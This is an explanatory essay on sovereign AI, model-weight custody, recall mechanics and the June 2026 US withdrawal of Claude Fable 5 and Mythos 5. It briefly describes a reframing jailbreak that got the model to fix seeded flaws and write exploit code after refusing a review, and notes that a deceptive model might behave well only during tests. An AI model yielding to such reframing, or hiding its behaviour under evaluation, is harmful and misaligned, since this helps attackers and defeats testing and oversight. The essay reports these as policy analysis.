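# Sovereign AI and Local Control of Frontier Model Weights

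## What governments ask for, and what recalling a model requires

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to bring AI models, computing power or data under its own control, though the term has no agreed definition. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) uses it for a policy of putting all three under domestic control. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026) calls full self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and takes sovereignty to mean having real choices among dependencies. By the institute's figures, the United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-center capacity. Nearly every other government that wants a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, has to get it from a company under another state's authority.

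Some governments seeking sovereign AI want their citizens' data to stay in the country. Others want the model to run on their own soil, or want a local company to operate it, or want a copy that nobody abroad can take away. The choice determines whether the developer can later recall the model, which means ending its use by shutting off service and making the remaining copies unusable. Recall matters to both the home state, whose law governs the developer, and the host state, where the model runs.

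### What a copy of a model is

A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. RAND, the American research organization, says they "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone with a usable copy and enough hardware can run the model, whether or not the developer agrees.

Most customers use a closed model such as Claude or GPT through an account, without access to its weights. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, from Brookings, puts this arrangement at one end of a spectrum, where users submit queries and get responses while the model's inner workings stay proprietary. Each request travels to a data center, where the provider's software checks the account and may screen the text. Chips that hold the weights in memory compute an answer, which the software can also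 screen before sending it back. The provider can log all of this, and it can carry out the simplest form of recall by refusing the customer's next request.

The weights can be copied out of that data center. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under fifteen minutes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, and would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Running a model this large is harder than moving it because the weights have to fit in memory. The same article describes laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, and a trillion parameters would need about eight times that memory just to load.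 Hardware therefore limits who can use a copy, though it would not stop a government that already has a data center.

Providers sometimes deliver closed weights to a customer. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived under armed guard at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the company's o3 model. Keating (2026) reports this in a Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage. OpenAI had announced the plan to put one of its models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running there on a classified network. The Atlantic Council article says that a closed model never leaves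 the provider's control. That is a fair account of what ordinary customers get, but it is the provider's choice rather than a technical requirement.

A developer can place encrypted weights on a machine in another country and keep the decryption key, so location alone does not determine who controls a copy. Custody of a model means practical control over every usable copy of its weights and over any decryption keys. A state can therefore host the hardware without having custody of the model.

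### Why governments want control

Fear of losing access predates the disputes of 2026. Chavez found it in the documentation of Japan's Fugaku language model and in a report by Australia's national science agency, which worried about foreign models being "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". Users did lose access in June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from two new Claude models and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this because it could not reliably comply with the restriction. At a G7 lunch that month, President Macron warned Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.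 The Tony Blair Institute concludes more narrowly that governments need domestic fallbacks for services such as health care and national security.

A second motive is jurisdiction over data. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council article presents the order as a warning to companies, but a foreign ministry could draw the same lesson, that whoever holds the records must obey the courts of its own country. Storing all data at home does not solve this by itself, because a foreign company can still manage and read it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localization, a rule that data must sit on domestic machines, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it.

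In public statements, governments cite language and culture most often. Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for eleven Southeast Asian languages. In Taiwan, Chavez reports, the national academy released a trial model for traditional Chinese that gave National Day as October 1, China's date. Governments cite defence least, though Chavez suspects that it motivates many of the projects. Industry is the easiest motive to justify to the public at home. Singapore hopes to become a regional hub, and Canada wants cheaper computing power for its start-ups and researchers. Chatham House, the London think tank, adds that dependence on foreign products does little to build public trust in AI, a concern that governments rarely put first.

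Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by a co-author of the Sovereign AI Index, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models. Of the 40 whose makers disclose how they built them, 23 start wholly or partly from a model someone else had published.

These motives don't all require the same remedy. A state that cares about its language can adapt a foreign model with local text. One that cares about industry needs chips and contracts. Continuity is harder to provide because the state wants protection against deliberate withdrawal, and a recall is a deliberate withdrawal. If a developer can withdraw a dangerous model from every customer in an afternoon, the developer's home state can use the same mechanism to withdraw a safe model from a country it wants to pressure.

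A single sovereignty score can hide a country's dependence on a foreign supplier. Singh and Sengupta propose the index S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where D, C, M and N are scores between 0 and 1 for data, computing power, control over models and fit with national norms, and each w is the weight the government gives that item. A weighted sum lets strength in one item make up for weakness in another. The model score M is the smaller of 1 and 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, where x is spending on models, a is how efficiently that spending turns into capacity, and θ is how far data and computing power reinforce each other. If θ is 1 and both D and C are close to 1, M is close to 1 even for a country that has spent nothing on models. That may be a reasonable measure of long-run capacity, but it is a poor guide to continuity, because the same country could lose a rented frontier model as soon as the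 supplier closed its account.

### Five arrangements, in order of how much control moves

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the most useful guide to what suppliers sell. It sorts the "sovereign" clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers. These tiers cover the middle of a longer range of arrangements, from a promise about data to another party holding the model weights.

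**Data residency** is the mildest arrangement. The supplier commits to storing a customer's data, and sometimes processing it, in a named country. OpenAI offers this in parts of Europe and Asia. The developer gives up no control over the model.

**In-country hosting** means that the developer, or the cloud company it works with, runs the model on machines in the host state's territory. The company running them is still foreign. Tier 1 of the Stanford scheme covers both this arrangement and the stronger forms of data residency. In this tier, the cloud company owns and operates everything and adds software controls. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke its access, after which Microsoft cannot read their data. The keys do not give customers control of the model. Microsoft and AWS have also promised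 to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that US law still applies to these clouds. Because the hardware is local, the host state's police can physically reach the machines. They could obstruct a shutdown or seize the machines, but whether they would then have a working model depends on where the model's keys are.

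Tier 2 is the **partner-operated cloud**, in which a local company runs a foreign company's technology under local law. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the French group Thales, builds on Google Cloud, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, builds on Microsoft Azure. Amazon owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, but Meinhardt and colleagues also place it in this tier because staff resident in the EU operate it. They judge its legal protection narrower. A partner makes recall harder to guarantee because the American company can't simply instruct its own employees, as it could if it ran the cloud itself. It has to rely on another firm, whose government may tell it to refuse.

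Tier 3 consists of **disconnected systems**, which run on secure premises with vetted local staff and no connection to the supplier. Engineers call a system air-gapped if it has no outside network connection at all. The buyers are mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure, so little is public. Meinhardt and colleagues mention systems in Malaysia and AWS's work for British intelligence agencies, but note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. They leave the tier off their maps because too little is disclosed. A remote command cannot reach a system with no connection, but the supplier may have built in a licence that expires unless the developer renews it.

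The most far-reaching option is **transferring the weights themselves**. A developer can give a copy to one recipient under contract or publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines a model published this way as open-weight. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter supporting publication that NVIDIA hosts, praises the control customers gain but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

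The Stanford tiers show who operates a cloud, where the data sits and whose courts can reach it. Meinhardt and colleagues do not address who holds the weights of a closed model that runs on one. The tier 3 label could apply to an installation with a developer's encrypted weights, with only an open-weight model, or with no frontier model at all. They come closest to the question when they discuss OpenAI, which they say sells access rather than ownership, since partner countries can adapt its models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. They disclose that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google. The funding does not seem to have biased the paper much in the sellers' favor, since its main finding is that these products often change how buyers depend on the sellers without ending that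 dependence.

None of this is public evidence that a foreign government has obtained the weights of a closed frontier model. Meinhardt and colleagues name no such government. The handover at Los Alamos was to the developer's own government, and so were the deployments that Harris and Cho describe in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a note for Congress. The note reports that Anthropic stated in 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks, and that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies in its classified systems. A secret transfer abroad remains possible, since many air-gapped systems are classified, but a contract that uses the word "sovereign" is not enough evidence that one has happened.

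### The steps of a recall

Some faults get through the tests that developers run before releasing a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give several reasons in *Deployment corrections*. Tests cover only part of what people will do with a general-purpose system, a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, such as by giving it tools or letting it act in loops. In one of their scenarios, merely raising the limit on prompts per hour makes such loops practical, and a political faction uses them to destabilize a small country's government. They define catastrophic risk as harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. If a fault could cause harm on that scale, the developer has a second chance only if it can undo the release.

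O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for this the way security teams prepare for break-ins, with monitoring, agreed triggers and people on call. Their framework assumes that the developer still controls access. They write that restrictions on openly released models are largely unenforceable, and they advise developers to take particular care where partners hold weights. Once others hold copies, a full recall has five steps: decide, stop serving, switch users to another model, disable the remaining copies, and verify.

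The decision to recall a model can come from its developer or from a government with power over the developer. US House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 that would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy. In an October letter to California's governor, Anthropic opposed any duty to build switches for entire models. It considers disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer more effective, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*. That preference is sensible for a hosted model, because the developer can see its customers and their agents. The developer can see neither on a disconnected copy, so the only remaining option is to shut down the whole model, and it may not be able to do even that.

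When requests pass through the developer's own systems, the developer can stop service quickly by closing the accounts or unloading the model from the chips. If a partner runs those systems, the partner has to do this. If the machine can't be reached from outside, someone inside has to do it.

When a model is recalled, its users need a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks in advance and identify customers, such as emergency services, whom a sudden cut would endanger. Users come to depend on a model quickly. In a Vox passage that van der Weij quotes, a Los Alamos official named Grider was "surprised how fast people became dependent" on the new model. A hospital with no substitute will ask for an exception, and a developer that expects such a request may delay deciding on a recall. Keeping an older, better-understood model on standby inside the country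 serves both the host state and the developer, because it keeps services running and makes the dangerous model easier to withdraw.

Before the developer or the host can delete the remaining copies, someone has to find them, including backups, test installations and versions that the customer has retrained. If the developer kept the decryption key, destroying it is better because this also disables encrypted copies that nobody can locate. It would not disable any decrypted weights that someone had extracted while the model was running.

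Verification suffers most when others hold the copies. An inspector can confirm that a given machine no longer contains the weights, but cannot rule out that someone copied a terabyte of data onto a drive the month before. A developer can check its own records if it has had custody throughout, but otherwise it must ultimately rely on the host's word.

### The steps of a modification

Modification means changing a deployed model or its safeguards by retraining the model, replacing the version, or altering the filters or monitoring. The developer decides on the change, prepares it, delivers it to every installation, moves users over, and checks that nobody still runs the old version. On a hosted service, all this can happen overnight without the customer doing anything. When the host controls its own copy, it may decline the change. If the change is meant to fix a dangerous fault, it works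 only once the faulty weights are gone, so modifying a local copy then also requires recalling the old version.

Many safeguards are not in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often they can query the model, restrictions on features (output filters, for example), bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The first four act mainly through the service around the model, where the developer can block an account or filter an answer. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, points out that a developer cannot monitor an open model for dangerous uses when it runs on other people's hardware. Training can build some caution into the weights, but according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, users who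 have the weights can remove it "with minimal effort". A government that received a copy could run its own filters and monitoring, perhaps conscientiously, but the developer would have no direct way of knowing whether it did.

Host states have their own reasons to distrust updates. The Australian agency feared abrupt changes as well as lost access. Singh and Sengupta warn that continuous updates can shift a model's behaviour and reintroduce foreign dependence into a system that began as a domestic one. A ministry that refuses an update may be guarding against these risks, but it may also be refusing an important patch.

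### Five developer powers

Recalling or modifying a model depends on five powers: to stop the model, to change it, to monitor its use, to limit who may use it and for what, and to know where the copies are. A developer can have some of these powers without the others. In June 2026 Anthropic could stop its two models worldwide, but by its own account it could not reliably limit them to the users the order still allowed. The table shows which powers the developer keeps by default under each arrangement. The entries are inferred from how the arrangements work, and a contract or a technical lock could change several of them.

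| Arrangement | Stop | Change | Monitor | Limit users | Know where copies are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the data terms | Yes | Yes |
| In-country hosting by the developer or its cloud | Yes, unless the host state intervenes physically | Yes | Yes, within local law | Yes | Yes, barring theft or seizure |
| Partner-operated cloud | Through the partner, or alone if the developer keeps the keys | Through the partner | Only what the partner passes on | Mostly through the partner | Largely, if the partner reports honestly |
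| Disconnected system | Not remotely; an expiring licence may stop it later | Only if the host installs the update | No live view | By contract, or by controls installed beforehand | At delivery; afterwards only by inspection or tamper-proof hardware |
| Weights handed to one recipient | Only by persuasion or legal action | Only if the recipient agrees | No | By contract only | The first copy only |
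| Weights published | No | No; it can only publish a newer version | No | Licence terms, hard to enforce | No |

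## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations use the model to find and repair software flaws. By Friday night, an order from the US Commerce Department had made both versions unavailable to all customers.

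### The order and the shutdown

Officials in Washington had worried about Mythos since April, when Anthropic gave an earlier version to 12 American companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that Anthropic then widened access with a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these, according to the Washington Post, was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

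Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, triggered the withdrawal by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

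An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026).

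Users lost access by about 10pm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organization on the list was American. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

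He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Some secondary accounts get the dates slightly wrong. Chatham House dates the shutdown to 13 June, but the code-hosting site GitHub (2026) posted a notice of the suspension on 12 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, places two letters one week apart, but they were 14 days apart.

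Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

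### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, not a formal ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs the Export Administration Regulations, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, usually to particular buyers, but the breadth of the June order is unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. Commerce could therefore take a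 product off the world market in an evening without first getting the rest of the government to agree.

For its authority, the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that risk reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a short list of countries to restrict every foreign national.

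The harder dispute is over what counts as an "export". When someone in Paris types a question to Fable 5 and reads the reply, it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that the government might claim to control. The first is the weights, which are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the servers when a customer sends a prompt. The second is particular answers, which might count because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition. The third is any access to the running model, which is what Commerce restricted.

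Commerce had previously taken the opposite view of access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

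The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a Chinese laboratory rebuild part of the model, providing that access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

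Lawyers disagreed about how much this weakens the order. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks stronger now that the text is public, because Lutnick named the models themselves rather than a class of dangerous answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, since a company facing criminal penalties will comply with an order before contesting it.

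### Whether the fault justified a recall

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter, so the public case for it rests on statements by officials and advisers. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it called a narrow potential jailbreak. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to the whole industry, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

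The technique was simple. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added more flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When the model refused, they asked it to fix the code instead, and it did. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and says all of them completed it.

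Anthropic is an interested party, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, sided with the company after reading the report, which Anthropic gave her. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that she was among dozens of practitioners who signed an open letter opposing the controls and pointing out that OpenAI's comparable tools faced no such restriction. The government's own testing does not clearly support its case. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

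There was a better argument for caution than the one Sacks made. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, outsiders had found a gap in them within three days, and the company itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks nearly everything. An official who could not tell how big the next gap would be might reasonably want the model offline for two weeks of testing. That reasoning would justify cutting off everyone, since a criminal in Chicago can use a jailbreak as well as one in Lyon. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios, so the additional people the order shut out were allies and foreigners living in the United States.

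### How it worked as a recall

The shutdown took a little over four and a half hours from the letter, or nine from the first telephone demand. Anthropic had to take only three of the five steps in a full recall: deciding, stopping service and moving users to another model. As far as anyone has reported, no customer held the weights, so the company had no copies to find and delete. The recall was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic still had the weights and could serve them again the day after Lutnick relented. Since this was about the easiest recall a developer could face, it offers little evidence of how fast anyone could get weights back from a foreign ministry.

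Many customers had never dealt with Anthropic directly. Some reached Fable 5 through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and others through Vercel's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to a choice of models. Both services dropped Fable 5. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, from devtake, quotes Vercel's suspension notice. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds also lost the model.

Buying the same model from a second supplier does not protect against a recall. The licence requirement covered two named models and depended on the user's nationality, so it applied however a request reached them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for corporate clients, warned companies to check even internal tools and automated agents that might be calling the models. A reseller also passes requests to a model that someone else can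 switch off, and when the controls ended it was Anthropic that promised to "re-enable access" on the three clouds.

Access to a second model gives some protection when one is withdrawn. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, and GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as unaffected. Most users went back to the models they had used the week before. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organizations can have come to depend on it. A recall after a year of use would have been far more disruptive.

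Cyber defenders could not replace Mythos 5 so easily, because Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards for their work. Some NSA analysts learned that Friday that they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA had itself pressed for the export controls that caused this loss, if the Post's account is right.

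### The same order against other arrangements

Suppose a foreign government had been using Fable 5 under one of the arrangements described earlier, and Lutnick had sent the same letter. The entries below are inferences, because Commerce has never tried this against most of those arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the letter would have achieved that night | What the host would have kept |
|---|---|---|
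| Data residency | The same shutdown | Its stored data |
| In-country hosting by the developer or its cloud | The same shutdown, unless the host state physically intervened | Machines, perhaps with encrypted weights that it could not use |
| Partner-operated cloud | A shutdown if the developer held the keys or the partner cooperated | A working model if the partner held the keys and refused |
| Disconnected system | Nothing, unless a licence happened to expire | A working model with the old safeguards |
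| Weights handed to one recipient | Nothing; at most a bar on passing them on | A working model |
| Weights published | Nothing | A working model, as would everyone else |

Moving the hardware would have changed very little. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, reached the same conclusion within weeks in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It wrote that hosting on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington but "would not suffice to prevent the risk of a kill switch".

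Local hosting could even have made it easier to cut off a foreign government. The June shutdown also affected Americans, and American customers and security experts joined the protest. If French ministries had a separate installation, the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to switch it off without affecting customers in the United States.

Under a partner-operated cloud, the French government could have told the French operator to keep the model running, and whoever held the keys would have decided whether it did. A disconnected system would probably have kept running for all 18 days of the order.

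Export control fits a model's weights best, as Rozenshtein says, and hosted access worst. Yet Lutnick's order ended hosted access within hours, and it could have done almost nothing about weights already in foreign hands. His letter restricted exports, re-exports and transfers, all of which involve moving something or giving it to someone new. A ministry abroad that already had a copy and kept running it on the same machines would arguably have done none of these. The threat of American prosecution would also have worried the ministry much less than it worried Anthropic.

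That ministry could also have missed the fix, because the new classifier is separate from the weights. If the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, the ministry's copy might have stayed dangerous.

### What foreign governments asked for

Three days after the order, leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies began arriving for their summit in Évian, France. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron warned about the switch and called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he thought it was good that US officials recognized the danger of such models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members besides the US were "quite annoyed and upset".

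Even the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) reportedly lost access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. So did Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order therefore seems to have shut out one of the few bodies outside the United States with experience of looking for this kind of fault. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, Chatham House reports, but the EU lost it days later.

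The response in Asia was quieter. Chris Cauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, told reporters in Seoul that he was "very confident" the models would return within days. The French council thought that Asian laboratories, like European and Canadian ones, now had a chance to hire foreign engineers away from American companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 five weeks after the order. The release gave foreign buyers another model that Commerce could not switch off, though nothing suggests that the order prompted it.

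Macron mainly wanted access to models that would stay in American hands. He forcefully urged Trump not to keep the best AI at home, and wanted security agencies to build "a smooth government-to-government relationship". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks at the summit about deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Such a scheme would give allies access, but Washington would still control the list of partners. Nine days later, Lutnick reserved the right to rewrite the list he had just drawn up. A dependable guarantee of access would have to limit that discretion.

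The French government also announced substitutes. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said on 16 June that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French developer Mistral, and that its domestic intelligence service would replace software from the American company Palantir with that of the French firm ChapsVision. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) quotes him as saying that France could not rely only on "the goodwill of certain partners". The council asked for more European computing power, public procurement that favours European suppliers and more research on frontier models. Choosing a supplier for an intelligence service takes longer than four days, so ministers probably used the order as an occasion to announce existing plans. The European Commission had announced its own technological sovereignty package earlier that month.

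None of the leaders asked for a copy of the weights in these public statements. The closest thing to such a demand is in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), in which two University of Surrey academics recommend negotiated guarantees of access, domestic control over running models, and open-weight models as a hedge. Governments may have assumed that Anthropic would refuse to hand over its most valuable asset. They may also have seen that Washington could block the transfer, because Commerce's authority is least in doubt when weights are sent abroad.

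### Fast recall and the incentive to escape it

The June withdrawal was encouraging in one respect for people worried about dangerous models, because a developer with custody of the weights took a model away from hundreds of millions of people before the end of the evening. The delay came from the argument over whether to do it. Anthropic could have stopped the models on Friday morning but chose not to, which suggests that getting someone to decide to withdraw a model will often take longer than withdrawing it.

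The same evening showed that a company's home state can force it to withdraw a model. The US government could not shut off the models itself, but it had legal power over Anthropic, which could. It did not need the company's agreement, a stated reason or a settled legal theory. Anthropic announced in a single statement that it disagreed with the order and was complying. Business and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, Woodward and Rogoyski add, without any contractual remedy.

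American policy had cut foreigners off from American software before. The French council recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. The council still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely, but it now treats the risk as real for frontier models.

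That gives other states a reason to seek alternatives, though so far they have complained more than they have acted. Macron first asked for access to be restored. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the allied reaction as mixed. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a Canadian developer, said that interest from abroad had risen, but her company sells competing models. Replacing models takes years and a great deal of money, and this order lasted 18 days.

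A government that keeps a copy of a model out of Commerce's reach also keeps it out of reach of the developer's safety team. This protects the government against another letter like Lutnick's, but it also gives up the shutdown it would want if the model proved dangerous. The developer's home state can make this choice easier or harder for others. Senator Mark Warner called for a law with clear rules for testing and approving frontier models, and Anthropic wants any power to block a deployment to rest on a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Allies could then at least check whether a recall was about safety. The process would help most if it let them see the evidence and kept an older model running for them in the meantime. A president could still use access to put pressure on other countries, but would find it harder to disguise that purpose.

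Washington has not moved far in that direction. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, without an export order. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the June controls ended. It had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model beforehand, although it had given similar American organizations access, according to Financial Times reporting in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either.

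## Gulf data centers: Stargate UAE, OpenAI for Countries and HUMAIN

Gulf governments are paying for some of the largest data centers outside the United States, and they expect American companies to run American models in them. The best documented is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will help operate. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is therefore a good test of whether local hardware can protect a government against a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. So far the UAE has gained local service and considerable bargaining power, but no public evidence suggests that it has a model it could keep running against OpenAI's wishes.

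### What OpenAI for Countries sells

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centers in the United States (OpenAI, 2025). A partner state gets help building data centers at home, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return, the partner invests in expanding the Stargate network, which OpenAI presents as a contribution to American leadership in AI. The company planned ten projects for the first phase.

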